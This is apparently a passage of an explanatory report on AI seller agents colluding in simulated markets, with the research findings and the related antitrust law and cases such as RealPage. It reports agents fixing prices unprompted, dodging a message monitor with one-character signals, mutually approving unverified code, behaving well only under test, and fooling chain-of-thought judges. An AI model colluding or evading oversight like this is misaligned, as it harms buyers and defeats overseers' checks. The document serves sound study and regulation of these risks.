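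## Market experiments in which AI sellers can talk

Private messages between rival sellers are among the agent communications most likely to cost buyers money. Researchers study these messages in simulated markets, where they can work out the competitive price in advance and open or close a channel between the sellers. Other experiments show how high prices can go when AI sellers have no channel.

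### When a high price lasts

Suppose two hinge suppliers have the same costs and sell to the same buyers every week. If both charge the same high price, each earns $100 a week. A supplier that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns $200 that week. The other supplier then cuts its price too, prices fall to cost, and neither earns anything afterwards.

Whether it pays to undercut depends on how much a supplier values later profits. Economists express this with a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1: a dollar next week is worth d dollars today. Keeping to the high price indefinitely is therefore worth

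100 + 100d + 100d² + … = 100/(1 − d),

while undercutting is worth 200. The high price holds if 100/(1 − d) is at least 200, so d must be at least 1/2. A supplier with a d of 0.95 values the high price at $2,000 and has no reason to undercut. With a d of 0.4, the high price is worth only about $167, and the supplier takes the $200.

More suppliers make the high price harder to sustain. If n suppliers share the same $200, each earns $200/n a week but can still take the full $200 by undercutting. The threshold for d rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three suppliers and 4/5 for five.

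The threat of a price war also works only if the rival notices the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds this condition to a similar model by giving each seller a probability, r, of detecting a cut. With the hinge suppliers' figures, the threshold for d becomes 1/(1 + r). If a supplier would notice only half of its rival's cuts, the rival's d must be at least 2/3 for the threat to work.

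Talk changes none of these thresholds as long as prices are visible, because a promise to keep the price up does not affect what a supplier earns by breaking it. If d is at least 1/2, the two suppliers can sustain any price between their cost and the monopoly price, and talking can let them agree on one in a single exchange of messages instead of finding it by trial and error. A supplier can also use messages to reassure the other that it will not cut first, or to explain that a low price was a mistake before a price war begins.

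### Five sellers in a double auction

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested the effect of letting AI sellers talk to each other. Five AI buyers and five AI sellers traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each round, the sellers named asking prices, the buyers made bids, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. If a bid of $94 was matched with an asking price of $92, the lot sold for $93. No agent could trade more than one lot per round.

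The researchers ran ten sessions without a messaging channel and ten in which each seller could send one message a round to the other four. The buyers did not receive these messages. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, and their instructions told them to maximise profit but did not suggest using the channel to collude. Further sessions kept the channel open and added oversight, pressure from management, or both.

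| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 | $613 |
| Channel | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 | $451 |
| Channel and oversight | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 | $365 |
| Channel and pressure | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 | $378 |
| Channel, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 | $450 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk. Their best evidence is the sellers' reasoning and asking prices. A language model given the sellers' reasoning, but not their messages, detected more signs of coordination when the sellers could message each other. Asking prices also moved closer together and stayed above $90, which the researchers treat as the competitive price.

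The evidence on what buyers paid is weaker. The average trade price was $2.81 higher with the channel, but the intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference. The sellers who talked also earned less, so they failed as a cartel. Their prices and profits imply roughly 43 sales a session with the channel and 79 without it, out of a possible 150, so they seem to have held out for prices that buyers often refused. Buyers were worse off too. On the same rough figures, their combined gain from trading was about $410 with the channel and $980 without it.

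The rules of this market make it an imperfect test. There are as many buyers as sellers, and each is limited to one lot, so a seller that already finds a buyer gains no extra sales by undercutting. The main temptation in the hinge suppliers' case is therefore missing. All ten agents could also trade at any price between $80 and $100, so competition would not necessarily force the price to $90. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, piloted a similar auction with a newer model and abandoned it, partly because new agents had no competitive behaviour to return to.

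### Oversight and pressure from above

In the sessions with oversight, the sellers' instructions included a warning that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of any seller it found colluding. Another AI agent read the messages and scored them from 1 to 4. The first score of 4 triggered a limit of five characters per message for the rest of the session.

The average price fell to $86.24, clearly below the $90.52 without oversight. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate within the limit by sending a single "~" or "↓", which could mean holding or lowering the price. One planned a message to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". The researchers introduced the warning, the monitoring and the penalty together, so they cannot tell which of the three lowered prices.

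Pressure from management cancelled the effect. In these sessions, the seller's chief executive told the agent in a message that the company was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission an agent that did not maintain healthy margins. Prices rose to about $96, with or without oversight. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some of this increase may not be collusion, because an agent under this threat has reason to hold out for a high price whatever its rivals do. Either way, an overseer who read only the messages between sellers would miss the cause, which was in each company's private instructions to its agent.

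### Agreements and whether sellers keep them

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two simulations in which sellers of identical goods could message each other and had no instructions to cooperate. In the first, one of three agents would try a higher price and the others would follow, so the price rose step by step. In the second, the agents agreed to fix prices from the outset. The paper classifies both as tacit collusion, although the second was an explicit agreement. Reports in February 2026 described agents making similar agreements by message in a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs. These cases show that agents can fix prices without being told to, but researchers would have to run the same market without messaging to find out how much it contributed.

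Sellers that agree to collude must also keep to the agreement when breaking it would be more profitable. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), two AI traders could send each other up to 30 words with each order, over sessions of 200 periods. To collude, they would have had to keep their orders small. Another model labelled a sample of the messages and found that 71% proposed or mentioned acting together. However, 44% proposed trading more. Only 25% proposed trading less, and most of these came in periods when trading little was the best choice anyway. None contained a threat against a trader that exceeded the agreed amount.

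The hinge suppliers' high price lasts only because a cut leads to a price war. Agents that agree on a price but never punish a cut lack this deterrent. The traders made no threats, but they could still retaliate, since a trader can do so through its orders without announcing it. They also ran on small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, and larger ones might bargain more shrewdly.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether sellers keep their word. Each seller would announce its intended strategy to the others before listing its goods, and a log would record the announcement and what the seller then did. Researchers could count broken promises without interpreting free text.

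### Collusion that outlasts its cause

Agents that have begun to collude may continue after an authority closes their channel. The best evidence comes from Cahyono's main experiment, which took place outside a market. Pairs of agents checked each other's programming work and could exchange only messages of up to 200 characters. A rule allowed approval only after an agent had received the other's complete log of the work, but every log was too long to send. The reward favoured approval, so the agents learned to approve each other's work anyway.

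Cahyono then told the agents that the reward had stopped. The pairs still approved each other's unverified work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Cahyono replaced one agent, the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to approve unverified work too.

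The habit depended on the agents' memories. Erasing both memories ended it in every pair. Erasing only the past messages ended it with GPT-6-Luna and cut it to 45% with Gemini, but had no effect on DeepSeek. If pricing agents behave in the same way, two sellers might still keep to the old price after an authority deleted their message history.

Widening the channel was the remedy that worked in all three models and left the agents' memories intact. Once the agents could send complete logs, they read the logs and rejected 133 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. These agents had broken the rule because they could not communicate enough to follow it, which is a reason to find out what a channel is for before restricting it.

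### High prices without a channel

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in 2024 that two AI sellers can also keep prices high when they have no way to message each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which repeats their experiment, describes how each agent receives its own instructions, sets a price, sees the results and writes down plans and insights for its own use in the next period. Agrawal and colleagues summarise the 2024 result as prices 30 to 40% above the competitive level.

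Keppo and colleagues tested whether silent coordination survives when sellers differ, as they usually do in practice. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost the sellers $1. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the price that would maximise their joint profit was $1.92. The agents had to learn from results how demand responded to price. The researchers told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to consider only the current period. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run.

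| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program | $1.51 to $1.58 | 2 to 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
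| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The results for patience and information agree with the model of the two suppliers. A short-sighted seller will undercut its rival, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot easily punish a price cut. The language-model agents tried to steady the price against Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. The programs did not respond, and the two sides never settled on a price.

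Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices. The larger model set the price and the smaller one learned to follow it, though the pair took longer to settle. Agrawal and colleagues also tried groups that mixed GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the average price fell between those of the two single-model groups, but the intervals for all three overlap. Using different language models for different sellers therefore looks like a weak safeguard.

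The figures for larger groups understate how far prices stayed above the competitive level, because Keppo and colleagues compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and the paper's demand formula puts it at about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Four sellers therefore charged about 23% more than the competitive price, and five about 15% more. The three sellers' average of $2.00 equals the price that would maximise their joint profit. Prices fell as the number of sellers rose above three, but even five sellers did not reach the competitive price within 1,000 periods.

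A more capable model kept prices higher even when the sellers differed. Two patient agents on GPT-5-mini charged $2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one agent was short-sighted, and 42% above it when one lacked price data. But the sellers would earn the most at $1.92, and at $2.31 each would earn only about 7% more than under competition. The high price may therefore be partly an error by the agents, though buyers would pay more in either case.

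### What a ban on private channels would achieve

A ban on private channels between rival sellers would remove the easiest way to agree on a price. It would not guarantee competitive prices, because patient agents in the silent experiments kept prices high by watching each other. Agents could also signal through the market. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a seller lowers its asking price by one cent to show that it wants to cooperate.

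An alternative to a ban is to let sellers talk where an overseer can read the messages. In the double auction, sellers under oversight charged $86.24 on average and sellers with no channel charged $87.71. The intervals overlap, so the monitored channel did about as well as no channel, and it would also leave evidence if the sellers made an agreement. Oversight had no visible effect once management pressured the sellers. The experiment did not test pressured sellers without a channel, so it does not show whether a ban would have worked better in that case.

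Restricting what sellers know about each other's prices may matter as much as restricting what they say. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the markup fell from 22% to 7% with DeepSeek and from 57% to 42% with GPT-5-mini. Keppo and colleagues relate this result to the American case against RealPage, which concerned the sharing of competitors' data through pricing software. Buyers can have a similar effect by keeping their bargains confidential, as with the furniture maker's offer of $2.40. Competition policy could therefore favour private channels between buyers and sellers while forbidding them between rival sellers.

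### A written prohibition and enforced rules

Whatever it decides about communication channels, an authority could also tell agents not to collude, or penalise them when the market shows signs of collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches in a market where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI firms each made two products. They could not message each other but could see past quantities, prices, profits and market shares. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, with each specialising in one product.

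In the first condition, the firms had instructions to make a profit and no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions also included a written prohibition on collusion and market division. The third added enforcement, which worked as follows:

- A program with fixed thresholds checked the public results for signs such as a single firm dominating a product. It did not use a language model.
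- Another program followed a published set of rules to impose penalties, starting with a warning.
- Fines took 35% of a firm's profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm that persisted could lose the right to produce for several rounds.
- Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour.
- A log that nobody could edit recorded every penalty, with the evidence and the rule behind it.

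The penalty is meant to make collusion unprofitable for a firm that has no scruples about it. If p is the probability of a penalty and S its expected size, p × S must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. For example, if collusion earns a firm an extra $100 and the authority penalizes it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least $400.

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, with three models playing against themselves and each other. They scored each run from 0 for no sign of market division to 4 for severe division.

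| Measure | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made almost no difference overall, but its effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score for every model and every pairing. It worked mostly by correcting firms after they had started to divide the market, since 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

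A written instruction to avoid collusion worked much better in the study by Keppo and colleagues. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents given the instruction charged $1.04, close to cost, instead of $2.31. The two studies used different wording and different kinds of market, so it is hard to say why the same model complied in one and not in the other. A company that relies on such an instruction would have to test it in the market where the agent will work. An authority would also have to check that the company had given the instruction, which Keppo and colleagues consider impractical at present.

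The enforced rules use only public results, so they would work even if the authority could not read any of the firms' messages to each other. But the same kind of measurement both triggered penalties and scored the outcome. A firm could learn to stay just below the fixed thresholds while still limiting its output, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

Specialisation is also an imperfect measure of harm. If each firm makes one product more cheaply than its rival, as in the experiment this one builds on, some specialisation saves costs and could benefit buyers. The study's benchmark allows for part of this, but its main scores measure who produced what, not the prices buyers paid. The fall in profits is hard to interpret because it includes the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave larger markets and firms that can message each other to future work.

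### The proposal to certify market agents

*Institutional AI* deals with agents that are already trading, while *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes testing agents before they trade. It argues that an AI agent that reasons in a chain of thought should need a certificate before it makes decisions that affect a market, because competition law generally looks for evidence of an agreement or an intention to collude, and AI sellers can do the same harm without leaving such evidence. If neither a company's instructions nor its agent's reasoning is reliable evidence, an authority has to judge the agent by its behaviour.

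The paper supports this with a pricing experiment similar to Keppo and colleagues', using a smaller DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. Two agents told to maximise profit started near the competitive price of $1.47. Over 300 periods they charged $1.67 on average and earned 44% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. Telling them to avoid collusion raised the price to $1.90 and lowered their profit.

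The researchers altered the model's internal states as it wrote to test whether the agents' reasoning revealed collusion. The agents captured between 1% and 78% of the extra profit, depending on the strength and direction of the change. Yet a language model that read their chains of thought put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout. Seven models acting as judges also failed to track the change in behaviour.

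This is good evidence that investigators should not clear an agent of suspicion just because its reasoning looks harmless, but weaker evidence that reasoning is useless to them, because the researchers changed the behaviour artificially. When the researchers instead told agents outright to collude, the chains of thought reflected it. METR's investigators also learned a great deal from the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

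The paper leaves the design of a full certificate to later work but sets out four requirements:

- The test must be secret and change often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass it.
- The examiner must judge the agent by its prices and profits. To pass, it must price sensibly near the competitive level, since an agent that merely fails to make money may still overcharge.
- The agent must face varied opponents, including copies of itself and agents known to collude.
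- The certificate must apply to a fixed set of instructions and lapse if the company changes them or retrains the model.

An agent might recognise the test and behave well only until it has passed. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly in emissions tests but polluted on the road. It suggests that examiners check the model's internal states for signs that it recognises the test, because its chain of thought may not show them.

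The paper also answers several objections, including that simulated markets are too simple to predict what happens in real ones. It replies that this objection would rule out learning from any simulation, and that some features of real markets, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons, make coordination easier. But real sellers also differ in patience and information, and these differences made coordination harder in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. The objection also applies to the certificate, because the test would be a simulation.

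Another objection is that people may lawfully watch their rivals and match their prices, so the law should not hold machines to a stricter standard. The paper answers that the law tolerates price matching by people because they find it hard to sustain without talking, whereas AI agents do not. That distinction is reasonable if AI sellers coordinate more easily than people would in the same market, but establishing this would require a direct comparison with human sellers.

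Courts already infer coordination from economic evidence, so critics could also say that existing law is adequate. The paper responds that high prices and stable market shares often have innocent causes, and that an authority with no record of an agreement would punish either too few companies or the wrong ones. A certificate avoids this problem because the examiner sets the costs and demand, and therefore knows the competitive price. However, the result would describe the agent's conduct only in the test, so an authority would still have to explain a high price in the actual market.

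The last objection is that technical fixes and competition between AI suppliers will solve the problem without a costly new requirement. The paper argues this is doubtful because sellers want agents that raise profits. It also reports that fines imposed by another language model had little effect, unlike the fixed rules in *Institutional AI*. Its case against simple instructions is less convincing because they worked much better in its own tests with GPT-5.4 and in Keppo and colleagues' tests with GPT-5-mini. The need for a certificate may therefore depend on which model a seller uses.

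Certification could also make sellers more alike. If a certificate covers only a fixed set of instructions, rival companies may adopt the same ones, including the same degree of patience. That could keep prices higher, because a difference in patience cut the markup from 22% to 10% in the DeepSeek experiments. The test against copies of the same agent would then be the most important part of the examination. Examiners would also have to run that test with a message channel open, because an agent that competes when it cannot exchange messages might still accept a rival's offer to fix the price.

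## RealPage and the law on sharing data through pricing software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that the software used competing landlords' confidential data to keep rents up. Competitors' secrets passed through a shared system that renters could not see and influenced the rents they paid, though the landlords' programs did not communicate with each other. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) describes the case as among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software. It is the closest large case to one in which sellers' AI agents share secrets, but it ended in a settlement, so the court never decided whether RealPage had broken the law.

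### How the software set rents

Two of RealPage's products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and the older YieldStar, took data from the programs in which landlords keep their leases and accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which includes the amended complaint, lists what each user agreed to share. The data, updated nightly, included:

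- the rent on each lease after discounts, and the discounts themselves
- the length and status of each lease
- the layout and amenities of each apartment
- the number of people who had visited a property or applied to rent there

RealPage also collected figures on future occupancy and gathered more data through thousands of phone calls a month. Renters and rivals could not get most of this from advertisements. For example, if a landlord advertises an apartment at $2,000 a month but gives a new tenant one month free, the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month over a year. RealPage's data showed this lower figure rather than the advertised rent.

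The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes how AIRM used the data. RealPage trained one model to predict whether a prospective tenant would apply for an apartment and two others to predict whether an existing tenant would renew. When a landlord ran the software, it combined these predictions with other data, including data from competing properties, and recommended a rent. The landlord could refuse the recommendation, but according to the complaint, refusing took more effort than accepting, RealPage's advisers pressed landlords to comply, and many landlords let the software accept its recommendations automatically.

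The software also had limits, called guardrails, which the department says tended to push rents up. For example, if competitors' data produced a floor of $1,800 and a ceiling of $2,200 for an apartment, the software could recommend $2,310 when demand was strong but would not recommend $1,710 when demand was weak.

### Why the landlords did not need to talk

A landlord with empty apartments normally has to guess what its rivals will do. If it holds out for $2,000 and they quietly offer a free month, it loses tenants, so it has a reason to offer a discount first. Pooled data reduces this guesswork. It also makes discounts harder to hide, which makes a high price easier to sustain. In the earlier model of two hinge suppliers, a supplier that noticed only half of its rival's price cuts was less able to deter them than one that noticed them all.

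The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to share its data and to use software designed to align prices. The department did not have to show that landlords had negotiated rents with each other. The landlords knew that their rivals were also sharing data and using the software. A manager at Greystar, one of the largest landlords, testified that she understood that competing users' data was pooled. In a July 2026 filing on another landlord, Willow Bridge, the department maintained that landlords understood the software's likely effect on their pricing.

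Much of the evidence for that understanding came from people's own words. A RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other." One landlord called another RealPage product's use of subscribers' private data "classic price fixing." The complaint also alleges that some landlords talked to each other at meetings RealPage held for its users. AI agents that exchanged the same data might leave no comparable statements, because no manager would need to explain the arrangement to anyone.

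The lawsuit also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of that market, and it told customers that no rival had comparable data. A supplier of AI agents could gain the same advantage if each new customer's confidential data made its agents better at pricing for the others.

### The settlement and its status

RealPage and the department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. It distinguishes between training the models and running them to recommend a rent.

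| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Running the software | RealPage may use public data and the property owner's own data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases |
| Geography | Existing models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas; new models may not distinguish between places at all |
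| Guardrails | Limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord sets its own |
| Recommendations | RealPage may not require landlords to accept them or reward those that do |
| Meetings and surveys | RealPage may not run new market surveys or host discussions of pricing strategies |
| Monitoring | An outside monitor serves for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months |
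| Duration | Seven years, though the department can end the terms after four |

The age limit reflects the length of ordinary leases. Only about 7% run for more than 12 months, and the settlement treats any lease data at least 16 months old as expired. An exception for new buildings lets the software use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area if a property has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable property.

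The monitor can interview staff and collect documents, and it reports to the department every year. The department can also inspect the software's code and ask how RealPage trains it. Inspecting an AI agent's code would reveal much less, because the agent's conduct also depends on its model, its instructions and the messages it receives.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continued (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). RealPage has since argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, but a group of states disputes this (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters who had sued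 RealPage and about 50 landlords in separate class actions will receive nearly $360 million under settlements a Tennessee court has approved (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

The federal settlement with RealPage bars most uses of competitors' confidential data in setting a rent. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* called it a "green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy", which seems too strong given the limits on confidential data. But landlords can still use software that reacts to advertised rents, and AI sellers in the silent pricing experiments kept prices high using only each other's visible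 prices.

### Agreements and parallel prices

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. Neither law prohibits parallel pricing on its own, so a single message promising not to go below $2.80 could be the deciding evidence in a case against the two hinge suppliers.

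Using the same pricing software as a rival is not enough to break antitrust law either. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a challenge to Las Vegas hotels' licences for the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not claim that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. Two suppliers that rent agents from the same developer would have a similar defence if the developer kept their data apart. If the developer used one supplier's private price floor to advise the other, its position would be much closer to RealPage's.

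In *Eturas* (2016), the EU Court of Justice considered a message sent to Lithuanian travel agencies through their shared online booking system. The system's administrator sent the message in 2009 to announce a 3% limit on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the limit. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined the agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

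The Court held that an authority could not infer that an agency knew what the message said merely because it had been sent. Other evidence could support that inference, as long as the agency had a fair chance to rebut it, for example by showing that it had not opened the message. An agency that did know of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it objected clearly to the administrator or reported the matter to the authorities. It could also rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.

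### Deals that no owner saw

Suppose one hinge supplier's agent writes to another's, "Nobody quotes below $2.80," and the second agent complies. No manager at either company reads the exchange. Under *Eturas*, the second supplier's liability would depend partly on whether it knew of the message, but that case concerned people who might not have opened their mail. Here the supplier's agent processed the message without its employer reading it.

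If a court treated the agent's knowledge as the supplier's, the supplier would need evidence that the agent had objected or kept quoting lower prices. If only a manager's knowledge counted, companies would have a reason not to read what their agents write, and private channels would make it easy to stay ignorant.

Another EU judgment from 2016, *VM Remonts*, suggests a middle course. It concerned an outside consultant who worked on rival companies' bids for the same contract. The Court held that a company could be liable for an independent contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. A supplier controls its agent's instructions much more closely than it controls a consultant. It would also struggle to argue that collusion was unforeseeable, because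 researchers have repeatedly seen AI sellers with a message channel agree on prices without being told to.

A similar argument in American law draws on *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), in which an appeals court held a hotel company responsible for a purchasing agent who joined a boycott against his employer's instructions. The agent was a human employee acting within his job. Courts do not ordinarily treat software as a legal agent in that sense, but they could treat it as a tool and hold its user responsible. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms, but that rule concerns whether ordinary sales are binding. In antitrust cases, courts usually look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and they would still have to decide whose state of mind to examine.

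Holding the supplier responsible seems the better rule in most cases because the supplier chose the agent, profits from the higher price and can restrict whom the agent contacts. The argument is weaker if an attacker took over the agent or if the developer changed the model without telling the supplier. In those cases the supplier would need records to show what happened.

### Evidence that is encrypted, deleted or unintelligible

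If the suppliers' agents encrypted their exchange, an authority could still demand the key or a readable log from either company. Deletion is a more serious problem when both sides delete the messages, though a court may draw conclusions against a company that destroyed messages it had a duty to keep. If the agents used their own shorthand or exchanged internal states, the authority might be unable to show that they made a promise even with a complete record.

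The authority would then have to rely on circumstantial evidence. It might show that the agents exchanged messages just before both prices rose, that neither supplier's costs had changed, and that the prices made sense only if each supplier expected the other to follow. *Eturas* allows an authority to combine such evidence. It is less convincing than a promise the authority could read, because the timing of a message does not reveal its content and a rise in demand could explain both price increases.

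Fines also deter less when a pact is harder to prove. If the suppliers gain $3,000 from their pact and unreadable messages cut the chance of a fine from 25% to 5%, the fine needed to deter them rises from $12,000 to $60,000.

### Rules that reach the software itself

Laws that regulate pricing systems can reduce the need to show that competitors exchanged messages. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices or terms it recommends. The law covers all industries and applies whether the competitors' data is public or confidential.

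AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law. Plaintiffs must describe a plausible agreement, but they do not have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent conduct. A hinge buyer who saw only the suppliers' prices would still need more than a suspicion, but with a plausible case the buyer could reach discovery, when a court can order the suppliers to hand over their agents' messages.

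New York's law, signed in October 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further within that market. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from two or more owners or managers. The prohibition applies to public as well as confidential data. RealPage challenged the law in court in November 2025, arguing that it restricts speech. Authorities could enforce such a rule without finding any messages between landlords, but the rule could also stop landlords from using public information in ways that help them fill empty apartments.

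Neither law was written mainly for agents that talk to each other. If two suppliers use separate agents from different developers, it is unclear whether a few messages between the agents make them a "common" algorithm. The ordinary prohibition on agreements would fit that case better, but it would again require proof of an agreement.

In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice stated the principle that firms should not price using insight from competitors' confidential data, but added that the limits depend on the industry and the facts. The settlement terms are therefore not a general code for AI agents. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge comes closer to one. It would bar the landlord from sharing, seeking or using rivals' confidential data to set rents, "whether directly or through an intermediary", and its examples include chats, shared documents and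 private meetings. That wording would almost certainly cover messages between two landlords' AI agents. The judgment would also bar the landlord from agreeing with rivals, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product.

### Which anti-cartel tools carry over

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how authorities' existing tools might work on AI agents. Audits are the easiest to adapt, because agents can produce detailed records of their messages, actions and stored memories. An auditor can also run tests that would be impossible with a human cartel, such as replaying an episode with the message channel closed to see whether prices fall. Some audits should happen at random times so that agents cannot learn when to behave well.

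The auditor still needs to know what competitive conduct would look like. Agents built on the same model may choose the same price without coordinating, because they reason alike. Idowu and colleagues point out that there may be no "smoking-gun" evidence, such as the minutes of a cartel's meeting, to distinguish this from coordination.

Sanctions need more adaptation. An authority or marketplace could lower an agent's reward, restrict its channels or exclude it from trading. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion between learning programs. The penalty probably worked by deterring sellers from being the first to raise prices, since sellers that already charge the same high price are not above the average.

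Penalties can work on an agent that does not fear them, provided it learns from them or takes them into account when it plans. But a ban on a particular agent is easy to evade, because its developer could make a small change to the model and release it under a new name. Fining the company that uses the agent avoids that problem, because the company keeps its identity and its money when it replaces the software. The company can then decide whether to retrain the agent or stop using it.

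Leniency programmes depend more heavily on cartel members knowing that they are colluding. The first member to confess escapes punishment, so each has a reason to confess before the others do. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel whose other members paid €2.93 billion. An agent that has learned to keep prices high may have no concept of a cartel or a confession. Agents rewarded for reporting may also make false reports or take turns colluding and confessing.

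Leniency can still encourage the companies to report collusion. A hinge supplier that finds the $2.80 message in its agent's log has a strong reason to report it to the authority before the other supplier does, so both companies have an incentive to read their logs. A supplier that cannot read its own agent's messages has little to confess or to offer as evidence in exchange for immunity.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a version of leniency that needs no confession, which Banerjee proposed in 2023. A marketplace guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. The two hinge suppliers in the earlier model each earn $100 a week at the high price, and a supplier that undercuts earns $200 once and nothing afterwards. Suppose the marketplace guarantees $100 a week after the first cut. With a discount factor of d, undercutting is then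 worth

200 + 100d/(1 − d),

while keeping to the high price is worth 100 + 100d/(1 − d). Undercutting is worth $100 more, however patient the supplier is. If both suppliers expect this, they should compete from the start, and the marketplace should never have to pay. The rule needs only public prices, so it would work even if the agents' messages were encrypted. Its weakness is that the guarantee must be credible, and suppliers might stage a price war to collect it.

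Market design also does not depend on fear or awareness. A buyer can ask for sealed bids or delay publishing past prices, so that suppliers' agents cannot immediately see and punish a price cut. Idowu and colleagues also recommend using different models for different agents, but in pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, pairing a large model with a smaller one barely lowered prices.

Some public buyers require each bidder to sign a certificate that it has not consulted its competitors. A false statement may be easier to prove than a cartel, and the person who signs is accountable for it. If an AI agent prepared the bid, that person could not honestly sign without checking whom the agent had contacted and what it had told them.

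## Confidential bargaining between agents in secure hardware

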